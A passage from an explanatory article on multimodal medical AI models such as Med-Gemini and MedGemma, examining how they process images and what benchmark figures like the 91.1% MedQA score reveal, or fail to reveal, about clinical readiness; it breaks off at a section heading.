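# Multimodal medical AI models such as Med-Gemini: what benchmark accuracy shows about clinical readiness

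## What these models are and how they are tested

A multimodal medical AI model takes in text together with medical images or signals, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a rash or the electrical trace of a heartbeat. It produces text, which may be an answer to a question, a suggested diagnosis or a draft radiology report. Developers usually build these models by training general-purpose ones further on medical data.

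Researchers compare these models mostly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, each with an answer key and a scoring rule. The best-known result concerns Med-Gemini, a family of medical models that Google built from its general Gemini models. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) reported that one of these models correctly answered 91.1% of the questions in the MedQA benchmark. MedQA imitates the US medical licensing exam and contains only text, yet people often cite the figure as Med-Gemini's accuracy on medical images or in diagnosis generally. How much such a score can show about use with patients depends on how the models work and what the questions test.

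### How an image enters a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for every possible next token. It adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A picture contains no tokens, so a second component, the image encoder, turns it into vectors that the language model can process.

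MedGemma, a smaller medical model that Google released in 2025 for anyone to download, is a useful example because Google has published details of how it works. Software first resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels. A hospital X-ray often has several times as many pixels, so some fine detail is lost before the model processes the image, though the MedGemma team found that many medical tasks worked reasonably well even at half that width and height. CT scans need an extra step because they record a wider range of tissue densities than an ordinary picture can hold. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes filling the red, green and blue channels of one colour image with three versions of the same slice, one adjusted for bone and lung, one for soft tissue and one for the brain.

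The encoder then divides the image into small patches and calculates vectors from them. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, each image becomes 256 tokens, or one token for every square of 56 by 56 pixels. These image tokens join the words of the question in one sequence, with a marker to show where the image ends. (In July 2025 Google fixed a version of MedGemma that performed slightly worse on images because it lacked this marker.) The language model then processes both kinds of token in the same way. Any word of the answer can depend on any part of the picture and any word of the question, but nothing in the design guarantees that it depends on the picture.

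### What medical fine-tuning adds

The encoder and the language model both begin with general training on ordinary images and text. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on data from a particular field or task. Each training example pairs an input with the text that the model should produce. Google's researchers generated the target texts for Med-Gemini's eye images from existing labels, and a typical one was "microaneurysm is present, hemorrhage is present". Much of the other material needed no labels, because hospitals already store X-rays with radiologists' reports.

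MedGemma's developers first trained the encoder on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and texts, nearly all of them small patches of tissue slides. They kept mixing in the original general images so that the encoder would not lose its earlier abilities. This training changed the encoder's output vectors somewhat, so they retrained the language model to work with them. They then trained MedGemma to imitate a larger model's responses to medical questions (distillation) and rewarded it for good answers on tasks with images (reinforcement learning).

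Google tested its general model Gemma 3 alongside MedGemma, a version fine-tuned for medicine. When grading diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from photographs of the retina, the small version of Gemma 3 chose the right grade in 14.4% of cases, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. The small MedGemma reached 64.9%. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions with and without images, MedGemma scored only slightly higher than Gemma 3, at 18.8% against 16.4%. The two results are not quite comparable, because MedGemma had trained on almost 200,000 retinal photographs from the same collection as the test images, whereas its developers had kept MedXpertQA out of its training. Fine-tuning clearly teaches a model to recognise kinds of image that were rare in its earlier training, but it is less certain how far the gain carries over to unfamiliar material.

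### The Med-Gemini family

Google used the name Med-Gemini for at least seven models, which it described in two papers in 2024. Saab and colleagues presented the first four, and *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* added three for medical imaging and genetics.

| Model | Starting point | What Google used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Difficult reasoning over text, with web search; also exam questions with images |
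| Med-Gemini-M 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Summaries of medical notes, referral letters |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Medical images, long patient records, video |
| Med-Gemini-S 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Nano | Electrocardiograms (heart traces) |
| Med-Gemini-2D | Gemini 1.5 Pro | X-rays, single CT slices, tissue, skin and eye images |
| Med-Gemini-3D | Med-Gemini-2D | Whole CT scans |
| Med-Gemini-Polygenic | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Disease risk from genetic data |

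The Med-Gemini models differ in how they process their inputs as well as in size. Med-Gemini-S 1.0 has a special encoder for the raw 12-channel heart signal, and additional connections (cross-attention) feed that encoder's output into the language model. Med-Gemini-3D processes a CT scan as if it were a video, with depth in the body taking the place of time. Med-Gemini-Polygenic receives a person's genetic risk scores for 7,415 traits arranged into small artificial images. In early experiments, the researchers found that separate encoders for flat images, volumes and genetic data worked better than a single encoder for everything.

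No single model earned all the scores reported for Med-Gemini. L 1.0 produced the MedQA result. It also produced the results on three of the first paper's image benchmarks, without any fine-tuning on medical images, while M 1.5 and S 1.0 produced the results on the other four. Saab and colleagues state openly that they "do not attempt to build a generalist medical AI system", because different uses call for different trade-offs in training data, computing power and speed. Corrado and Barral (2024) were less precise in Google's announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*. They credited "Med-Gemini" with the MedQA score and, two paragraphs later, with records on image benchmarks, so a reader could easily assume that one model achieved both.

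### Predecessors, successors and clinical use

Med-Gemini came out of an earlier line of Google models called Med-PaLM. Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 handled text, and a later version, Med-PaLM M, added images. In April 2023, *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare* (Gupta and Waldron, 2023) announced limited access to Med-PaLM 2 for Google Cloud customers.

When Med-Gemini launched, Corrado and Barral stated that it "is not a product offering available for commercial use" and invited research partners to get in touch. About a year later, The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reported that a "trusted tester" programme for Med-Gemini had stopped taking new entrants. The reporter inferred that pilots in real medical settings were probably under way, but Google did not confirm this. By February 2026, Google listed Med-Gemini among its "Legacy Models", offered no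 download of its weights (the numbers set in training that are needed to run the model), and had closed all its online access programmes for researchers. On this evidence, Google never offered Med-Gemini for routine clinical use, and hospitals now have no public way to obtain the model that scored 91.1%.

MedGemma's weights, by contrast, are public. Google released them in May 2025 and followed with version 1.5 in January 2026, which Google Research presented as an improvement for medical imaging. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026 as *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026). *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the next generation on 3 December 2026, again as a base for developers to build clinical tools on. Its small model answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, against 69.1%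 for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). The small MedGemma model of May 2025 scored 64.4%.

Releasing a model's weights openly does not mean it is approved for use on patients. In the model card for the first MedGemma, Google states that the outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment, and leaves developers to adapt and test the model for their own purposes. Some developers are doing so. Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, mentions a text-message service for expectant mothers in Tanzania and a hospital in New Delhi that is adapting the model for outpatient triage and skin screening.

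The gap between medical and general models is now small on some tests. On MedAgentBench, which tests how well a model uses digital tools for medical tasks, the larger MedGemma 2 scores 86.3%, while the general Gemma 4 model of the same size scores 81.3% without the medical training. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now routinely accept images, and anyone can ask them medical questions.

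### The anatomy of a benchmark question

Visual question answering, or VQA, is the task of answering a question about an image. A typical item looks like this invented one:

> A 23-year-old man comes to the emergency department with sharp pain on the right side of his chest and shortness of breath. Both began suddenly two hours ago, while he was sitting at his desk. He is tall and thin, and he smokes. His pulse is 104 beats per minute and his oxygen saturation is 93%. *[Chest X-ray]* What is the most likely diagnosis?
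>
> (A) Pneumonia
> (B) Pneumothorax
> (C) Pulmonary embolism
> (D) Rib fracture

The short patient story is the vignette. The answer key holds B, a pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The other three options are distractors. A scoring program finds the letter in the model's response and compares it with the key: a match counts one, anything else counts zero. The model gets no credit for sensible reasoning that ends in the wrong letter, and it loses no more for missing a dangerous condition than for missing a trivial one. (A well-read student might pick B here without looking at the X-ray, since sudden pain in a tall, thin young smoker is the textbook story.)

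Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. MedQA's test set has 1,273 text-only, four-option questions, so each one changes the score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on how the wrong options are chosen. For a skin benchmark, the MedGemma team used photographs of 1,996 patients with 136 different conditions, and for each patient offered the true condition alongside three others picked at random. Random options are often easy to rule out because they look nothing like the true condition, as with a fungal infection and a mole. A dermatologist has to choose among all the conditions that resemble the patient's, without a list of four that is known to include the right answer.

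Scores also depend on how a model is tested. The MedGemma team noticed that general models could do better if the instructions began by telling them that they were a helpful medical or radiology assistant, so it added such a line. The large text-only MedGemma scored 87.7% on MedQA in one set-up and 89.8% on the same questions with a "best-of-5" method, which draws on several attempts at each question.

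When a question has no options and the model answers in its own words, researchers often use a score called token F1, which measures the overlap in words between the answer and a reference. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

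If the reference is "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung) and the model answers "left pleural effusion", two of the three words in each phrase match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. But the answer names the wrong side of the body, and a doctor who relied on it to put in a drain would harm the patient.

### From accuracy to clinical readiness

Accuracy combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, but medicine has older measures for disease tests that keep them separate. Suppose a model checks the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a pneumothorax. It flags 40 of those 50 and correctly clears 912 of the other 950.

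Its accuracy is 952 out of 1,000, or 95.2%. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a test clears, is 912 out of 950, or 96%. A program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would have an accuracy of 95%, almost the same as the model's, but a sensitivity of zero.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 200 answers, each with 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. If only 140 are, the model is overconfident, and a doctor who relies on the stated confidence will check its answers too little.

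A system is clinically ready when evidence shows that it is safe and useful for a stated intended use, with real users and patients. The intended use specifies the purpose, users, patients and setting. For example, a hospital might want a model to move suspected pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) to the top of the radiologist's reading list in an adult emergency department. The evidence would then have to show how many pneumothoraces the model misses among patients in such a department, and whether the patients it flags are treated sooner.

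## Where the 91.1% figure comes from

A Med-Gemini model correctly answered 91.1% of the 1,273 four-option questions in MedQA's test set. The questions were text only, with no X-rays, scans or photographs, and the test involved no patients to question or examine.

Some press headlines presented the figure as diagnostic accuracy. Analytics India Magazine published *Google's Med-Gemini Model Achieves 91.1% Accuracy in Medical Diagnostics* the day after the paper appeared, with a picture of an X-ray at the top. The article correctly links the figure to MedQA, but someone who read only the headline could think that the model diagnoses nine in ten patients correctly. Sharma (2024) also used "91.1% Accuracy in Medical Diagnostics" in the title of *Med-Gemini* and cited MedQA in the text.

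Both articles also overstated the advance. Analytics India Magazine wrote that Med-Gemini had beaten "the previous best by 4.6%", but that was its lead over Med-PaLM 2, Google's earlier model. Microsoft researchers had already achieved 90.2% with OpenAI's GPT-4, and 90.6% with a larger version of the same method, so Med-Gemini's lead over the best published score was 0.5 percentage points. In Google's announcement, Corrado and Barral compared the score only with "our prior best", which may have contributed to the confusion.

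Saab and colleagues also tested diagnosis more directly. They gave the same model 303 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to list ten possible diagnoses, with no options to choose from. Its first diagnosis was correct in 30.7% of cases, and its list included the correct one in 72.3%. These cases are much harder than those seen in everyday practice. On the 159 that concerned internal medicine, clinicians without a search engine put the right diagnosis first only 15.5% of the time. The model's score depends heavily on which cases it gets and how it has to answer, so neither 91.1% nor 30.7% can be taken as its accuracy in diagnosis generally.

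### The questions in MedQA

Jin, Pan and colleagues collected the MedQA questions from professional medical board exams for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). The English part has 12,723 questions: 10,178 for training models, 1,272 for adjusting them during development and 1,273 for the final test. The best method Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

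In a typical question, a 20-year-old woman has had heavy periods and bruised easily for years. Her mother also bruises easily, and in one test the woman's blood clots slightly more slowly than normal. The options for the most likely cause are haemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant, protein C deficiency and von Willebrand disease, and the last is correct.

By the time a model receives the question, someone has already asked about family history and ordered the right blood tests. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* that such questions are based on the assumption that the information provided is enough to choose an answer. A real patient's records and test results may not be enough to decide.

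### Training on questions from the same source

MedQA's training questions, which Google used to fine-tune Med-Gemini-L 1.0, come with the correct letter but no explanation of why it is correct. Google's researchers wanted the model to learn from explanations, so they had it write its own, a technique known as self-training. It worked as follows:

1. For each training question, the model wrote search queries, and software sent them to a web search engine.
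2. The model wrote two explanations of its answer, one using the search results and one without them. Five expert examples of each kind showed it what a good explanation looked like.
3. The researchers discarded every explanation that ended in the wrong option.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining explanations, had the improved model write new ones, and repeated the process until its performance stopped improving.

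Self-training raised the model's accuracy on MedQA by 3.2 points. However, the filter in step 3 checks only the final answer, so an explanation that reaches the right option through faulty reasoning can stay in the training data. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used a similar filter on GPT-4's explanations and acknowledged this problem.

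Saab and colleagues list 30,856 text examples for fine-tuning, and all but 325 are MedQA training questions or explanations of them. This is a normal and legitimate use of a training set, and the test questions were separate, although that doesn't rule out the model having memorised test questions from elsewhere. Because the model was trained on about 10,000 questions from the same source as the test, in the same style and four-option format, its MedQA score is weak evidence of how it would handle questions in other forms.

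### Votes, entropy and web search

During the test, the model answered each question several times, writing out its reasoning each time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so these attempts can produce different answers. If the answers mostly agreed, software accepted the most common one. Otherwise, the model searched the web and tried again.

The researchers measured the scatter with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For four options, the formula is:

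H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Each p is one option's share of the votes, and an option with no votes adds nothing to the entropy. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 bits when all the votes go to one option and 2 bits when they are spread evenly over the four options.

Suppose the model answers a question 11 times, and 10 votes go to one option and 1 to another:

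H = 10/11 × log₂(11/10) + 1/11 × log₂(11) ≈ 0.44 bits

If the votes are instead split 5-4-2-0, the entropy is much higher:

H = 5/11 × log₂(11/5) + 4/11 × log₂(11/4) + 2/11 × log₂(11/2) ≈ 1.49 bits

With a threshold of 1 bit, for example, the software would accept the majority answer in the 10-1-0-0 case and start a search in the 5-4-2-0 case. The model would then use its conflicting answers to write three search queries that might settle the disagreement. The software would add the search results to the question, and the model would again answer several times. For MedQA, the researchers used four rounds of this procedure.

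Without search, the model scored 87.2%. Its accuracy improved with each round of search and reached 91.1%, or about 50 more correct answers. The 91.1% is the score of a model combined with a voting procedure and a search engine. A doctor using the model without search should expect accuracy closer to 87.2%, even on exam questions.

Entropy measures disagreement among the model's answers, which is only a rough guide to error. If the model gives the same wrong answer 11 times, the entropy is zero and no search takes place. The search results can also mislead. Saab and colleagues did not restrict them to authoritative medical sources or analyse their accuracy or relevance. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) note in *From Small to Large* that copies of these benchmarks are widespread online, so a search could even bring up a test question together with its answer.

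The researchers used this search procedure only on text benchmarks and left its use with images for future work. Med-Gemini-L 1.0 therefore answered questions that included images without the method that had raised its MedQA score from 87.2% to 91.1%.

### How precise the score is

The 1,273 test questions are a sample of all the similar questions that examiners could have written. A different sample would have produced a slightly different score, even with the same model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers report the size of this uncertainty, and gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy score p on n questions:

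SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.911 × 0.089 / 1,273) ≈ 0.008

The standard error is 0.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 89.5% to 92.7%. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. It doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key or show how the model would do on other kinds of questions or with patients.

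GPT-4's 90.2% falls inside this interval. Nori and colleagues obtained it without fine-tuning, using a method they called Medprompt. For each test question, software found the five most similar training questions and showed them to GPT-4 as examples, with explanations that GPT-4 had written earlier. GPT-4 then answered five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the majority answer counted. With 20 examples and 11 answers per question, the score rose to 90.6%. Med-Gemini therefore answered about 12 more questions correctly than the standard version of Medprompt and six or seven more than the larger one.

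Two systems may differ in accuracy even if their intervals overlap. Because both systems answered the same questions, they can be compared question by question, a more precise method that Miller recommends. This comparison depends on the questions that only one system got right, since the others don't help determine which system is better.

Med-Gemini's lead of 12 questions could have arisen in very different ways. Med-Gemini may have got 12 questions right that GPT-4 missed, while GPT-4 got none right that Med-Gemini missed. If the systems were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 tests. Or Med-Gemini alone may have been right on 60 questions and GPT-4 alone on 48. Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Saab and colleagues took GPT-4's total from the earlier paper, and the totals alone don't show which case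 is closer to the truth. On this evidence, it is unclear whether Med-Gemini was better than GPT-4 with Medprompt, even on MedQA.

Freyer and colleagues give a real example of a gap of similar size. They tested "decision models", which pick one of the listed options and give a probability for each instead of writing text. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, scored 0.79 points higher on MedQA than another, JEV. Luna correctly answered 70 questions that JEV got wrong, and JEV correctly answered 60 that Luna got wrong. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.51 points in Luna's favour to 0.94 points in JEV's, so the test does not show which is better.

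Small gaps like these are common in model rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, re-analyses one public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant. Researchers can make a paired comparison more precise by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results. For a 164-question test, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at about 4 points with single answers and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

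### Mistakes in the test itself

Some MedQA questions refer to a missing figure, and some official answers are wrong or out of date. To find out how many, Google recruited 18 primary care physicians in the US, and at least three reviewed each test question.

Each physician first answered the question without seeing the official answer, and could choose more than one option. The physician also noted whether the question referred to missing information, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it might change the answer. After that, the physician saw the official answer and could revise the choice. This order kept the official answer from influencing the judgement about missing information. Physicians spent slightly more than four minutes on each question on average.

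The physicians often disagreed, so the researchers repeatedly drew committees of three from the ratings for each question. Under the strict rule, they counted a problem only if all three members of a committee reported it. The average results were:

| Problem | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong official answer | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one acceptable answer | 0.7% | 9 |

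Together these make up 7.4% of the test. (In its announcement, Google gave the same total but mentioned only missing information and multiple interpretations, not wrong answers.) When the researchers removed these questions, Med-Gemini's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.8%. Under a looser rule, which required only a majority of the committee to reject a question, they removed up to 20.9% of the questions and accuracy rose to 92.9%.

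Med-Gemini was wrong more often on faulty questions than on sound ones, but faulty questions do not explain most of its errors. The model got about 113 questions wrong in the full test. It scored 91.8% on the questions that passed the strict check, so about 97 of those errors remained after the faulty questions were removed.

The physicians' own answers show how hard it is to establish a correct answer in medicine. Any two physicians' choices overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the official answers, and by about 75% afterwards. Many may have realised their mistakes, since the questions cover more specialties than a primary care physician can be expert in. But some may have deferred to the official answers, in which case more than 2.9% of those answers could be wrong.

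Freyer and colleagues identified 108 test questions that seemed to refer to visual material and recalculated every model's score without them. The scores changed by about one point at most. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had answered 104 of the 108 correctly without seeing any pictures. The researchers did not check whether each picture was necessary, and in many cases the written description was probably enough. So even the MedQA questions that mention images don't test whether a model can interpret images.

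### MedQA scores in 2026

Scores on MedQA have risen quickly since 2020, and Med-Gemini's result is no longer exceptional:

| Year | System | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best method tested by Jin and colleagues | 36.7% |
| 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | 60.2% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 86.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini-L 1.0 with web search | 91.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.9% |

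Freyer and colleagues ran their tests in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 1,232. Neither is a specialised medical model. Both ran at a low reasoning setting, without web search or voting, and cost less than a dollar per thousand questions. Of the 15 set-ups of general language models tested, 11 scored higher than Med-Gemini had.

Smaller models have caught up too. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 91.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. For comparison, they cite a pass mark of 60% and a human expert score of 87%. All 12 models in their main comparison correctly answered the same 52% of MedQA questions, so more than half of the test no longer helps to tell these models apart. There were only 12 questions that none of the models answered correctly.

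Scores also have little room left to improve. GPT-6.1 Sol got 40 questions wrong, about as many as the 37 for which Google's physicians rejected the official answer, though these may not be the same questions. As scores approach 100%, a model can improve further only by giving some answers that physicians consider wrong, so a higher score is no longer a clear sign of better medical knowledge.

Changing the test set-up can shift a model's score by far more than the gaps between leading models. Google reported 64.4% for the small MedGemma model of May 2025, but Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 85.6% when they used it through an outside company's service. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 21 points, so the instructions, the amount of reasoning or the way the service ran the model must have made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 92.1% in *MedPRMBench* (2026) under yet another set-up, with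 instructions to output only the letter of its answer. Rankings that combine scores from different papers are therefore unreliable.

MedQA is still useful for telling strong models from weak ones. The smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored between 67.5% and 94.0%, a difference that matters to a hospital that can use only models it runs itself. A poor score is a good reason to reject a model for work that requires broad medical knowledge, but a high score is not enough to accept one.

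The test can also measure calibration. Freyer and colleagues looked at the answers that decision models had given a probability of at least 90%. The average probability of these answers was about 98% for both JEV and another model, Solar Decide. JEV was right on 98.3% of them but Solar Decide on only 89.2%, so Solar Decide was clearly overconfident.

Saab and colleagues warned in 2024 that further gains on MedQA alone "may not directly correlate to progress in the capabilities of medical LLMs" (large language models) on real-world tasks. Later results support this warning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, whose tasks include selecting procedures and filling in missing medications. Several models that had gained on MedQA through medical fine-tuning, including the small MedGemma, did worse on MR-Bench than the general models they were built from. The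 best model in that comparison, GPT-5, scored 64.1%.

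## Med-Gemini's scores on questions with text and images

Saab and colleagues also tested Med-Gemini on seven benchmarks that pair each question with a medical image or, in one case, a heart trace. The scores range from 57.7% to 93.5%. An average of the seven would mean little, because three different models produced them and two of the benchmarks measure word overlap instead of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Med-Gemini model | Trained on this dataset? | Score | Previous best |
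|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | 934 | L 1.0 | No | 69.7% | 61.0% (GPT-4V) |
| USMLE-MM | 46 | L 1.0 | No | 93.5% | 80.4% (GPT-4V) |
| MMMU health and medicine | 150 | L 1.0 | No | 67.3% | 64.7% (GPT-4V) |
| ECG-QA | 41,093 | S 1.0 | Yes | 57.7% | 51.6% (GPT-4 with SE-WRN) |
| Slake-VQA | 2,070 | M 1.5 | Yes | 87.5 (token F1) | 89.3 (Med-PaLM M) |
| Path-VQA | 6,761 | M 1.5 | Yes | 64.7 (token F1) | 62.7 (Med-PaLM M) |
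| PAD-UFES-20 | 460 | M 1.5 | Yes | 85.9% | 88.0% (Med-PaLM M) |

The last column gives the best earlier result that Google listed. GPT-4V is the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Med-Gemini did not beat Med-PaLM M, an earlier Google model, on Slake-VQA or PAD-UFES-20.

### Benchmarks without training on medical images

Med-Gemini-L 1.0, the model that produced the MedQA score, was evaluated on three of the tests. Its ability to process images came from the general Gemini model it was built on.

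The NEJM Image Challenge is a weekly quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model receives a picture, such as a photograph of a rash, an X-ray or a tissue slide, with a question and often a few lines about the patient, and must choose one of five answers. Med-Gemini answered about 651 of the 934 questions correctly (70%), about 81 more than GPT-4V. The 95% interval for Med-Gemini's accuracy is about 67% to 73%, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

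USMLE-MM is a much smaller test. Google built it from the 46 multiple-choice questions with images in the official sample exams for the US medical licensing exam. Med-Gemini got 43 right (93.5%), and each question is worth 2.2 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives an upper limit above 100% here. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a range of roughly 82% to 98%.

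The results for the exam's three stages are even less certain. Med-Gemini scored 100% on Step 3, but that part had only 13 questions. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly would get all 13 right about once in 18 attempts.

GPT-4V got 37 of the 46 right, six fewer than Med-Gemini. As with MedQA, the totals don't show how many questions only one of the two models got right, so it is unclear whether the lead is more than chance. The sample exams are also free to download, so either model may have been trained on some of the questions.

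MMMU is a large set of university-level questions with images from many subjects. Google used 150 of them, covering basic medical science, clinical medicine, diagnostics and laboratory medicine, pharmacy and public health. Most are multiple-choice, and a few require a short answer. Med-Gemini answered 101 correctly (67.3%) and GPT-4V answered 97 (64.7%). The 95% confidence interval around Med-Gemini's score extends about 7.5 percentage points either way, so a gap of four questions is too small to show that one model is better.

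### Benchmarks with training on the same dataset

Google fine-tuned the models on training questions from the other four benchmarks, as it had for MedQA, so these scores are also weaker evidence of how well the models would perform on unfamiliar material.

In ECG-QA, Med-Gemini-S 1.0 receives the raw 12-channel signal of a single electrocardiogram and a question about it. The answer may be a yes or no, a choice between options, or the names of features in the trace, and it is correct only if it matches the key exactly. The published accuracy is an average across question types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

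Med-Gemini beat the best earlier system on this test by less than one percentage point, although Google's comparison shows a gain of about six. Google lists the previous best as 51.6%, scored by GPT-4 using the output of SE-WRN, a separate network for heart signals. But an appendix to the same paper mentions M³AE, an earlier specialised heart-signal model that had reached 57.6%. Med-Gemini scored 57.7%, and a second version, for which Google also retrained the language model, scored 58.4%.

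Slake-VQA contains CT scans, MRI scans and chest X-rays. Its questions, in English and Chinese, are about details such as the organ shown, the plane of the scan or the position of an abnormality. Path-VQA has similar questions about pathology images from textbooks and online libraries. Med-Gemini-M 1.5 gives free-text answers in both.

These questions are far simpler than those in a medical exam. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, criticise both benchmarks for pairing isolated images with automatically generated questions and no patient history. Slake's questions follow fixed templates, so a model that has trained on thousands of them can learn which answers usually go with which template. (Zuo and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark, but the point about templates holds regardless.)

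The test sets also contain fewer images than their question counts suggest. The English half of the Slake test has 1,061 questions about 96 images, an average of 11 per image. If a model misreads one scan, it may get several answers wrong. If the score is treated as an accuracy, its margin of error would be about 2 points with 1,061 independent questions and nearly 7 points with 96. The true margin lies somewhere between, so Med-Gemini's shortfall of 1.8 points against Med-PaLM M could easily be chance.

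PAD-UFES-20 is a set of 2,298 smartphone photographs of skin lesions from a clinical programme at a Brazilian university. The model gets a photograph and 14 details about the patient and the lesion, including age, smoking, history of cancer, the lesion's diameter and whether it itches or bleeds. The model must choose one of six conditions, three of which are cancers.

### How wrong answers earn a high token F1

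Slake-VQA and Path-VQA are scored by token F1, the measure of shared words that gives "left pleural effusion" 67% when the correct side is the right. Negation can produce an even higher score for a worse mistake. Suppose the reference answer is "no evidence of pneumothorax" and the model answers "evidence of pneumothorax". All three of its words appear in the reference, so precision is 100%. Three of the reference's four words appear in the answer, so recall is 75%:

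F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.86

The model scores 86% even though it reports a collapsed lung in a patient who doesn't have one. The answer "both lungs fully expanded", which rules out a collapse, would have scored zero because it shares no words with the reference answer.

An average F1 also mixes different kinds of question. About half of Path-VQA's questions need only a yes or no, and for a one-word answer F1 is either 0 or 100%, just like accuracy. Random guessing on those questions alone would add about 25 points to the overall score. Med-Gemini's 64.7 could come from scoring about 90% on the yes/no questions and 40 on the open ones, or about 80% and 50. Readers would need separate scores for the two kinds of question to judge whether the model can describe a tissue slide in its own words.

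### When the same patient is in the training and test sets

Google first split PAD-UFES-20 into training and test sets the same way it had for its earlier model, Med-PaLM M, so that the two models' scores would be comparable. That split assigns each photograph separately, so photographs of the same patient can end up in both sets.

The test is easier when photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data. For example, a 61-year-old smoker might have two photographs of a cancer on his nose. The model is trained on the first one, along with the correct diagnosis and 14 details about him. It is then tested on the second photograph with almost the same details, and it can reach the right answer by matching the patient, without any skill in dermatology. A doctor would normally use the model on patients who weren't in its training data.

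Saab and colleagues then retrained the model with a patient-level split, which puts all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.8%, so the error rate rose by about half. The old and new test sets contain different photographs, so some of the drop could be due to chance, but a 7-point gap would rarely arise by chance alone if the two test sets were about the same size.

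The 78.8% score is the better estimate of how the model would do with new patients at the same clinics, but there is no earlier score to compare it with. Med-PaLM M's 88.0% came from the easier split and may be inflated in the same way.

### Similar images in the training data

Test material can also appear in the images and text used for a model's general training, a problem known as contamination. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) looked for signs of it in Slake and Path-VQA by comparing their test images with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers that many open models train on.

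One image encoder found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the English Slake images, and a stricter encoder found one for 4.2%. Path-VQA had almost none. When the researchers inspected 20 of the flagged images by eye, the matches were the same type of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one possible copy. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a close match is weak evidence that a model was trained on the test image itself.

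Xu and colleagues also tested whether models had memorised the questions. A model that has trained on a benchmark file should assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from Alibaba, showed this pattern on Slake. LLaVA-OneVision showed it on Path-VQA, but so did BLIP-2, an older model with no medical training. The researchers concluded that the Path-VQA result arose because the file groups questions by slide. Two other detection methods also flagged BLIP-2, and the researchers advise against using either alone.

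The study covered open models, so it doesn't show whether Med-Gemini had seen any of the test questions. But Google fine-tuned Med-Gemini-M 1.5 on almost 30,000 captioned images from PubMed Central papers, so a similar overlap with Slake is plausible. As a result, Slake's scans probably resemble the model's training material more closely than a hospital's own scans would.

### The 44.5% margin over GPT-4V

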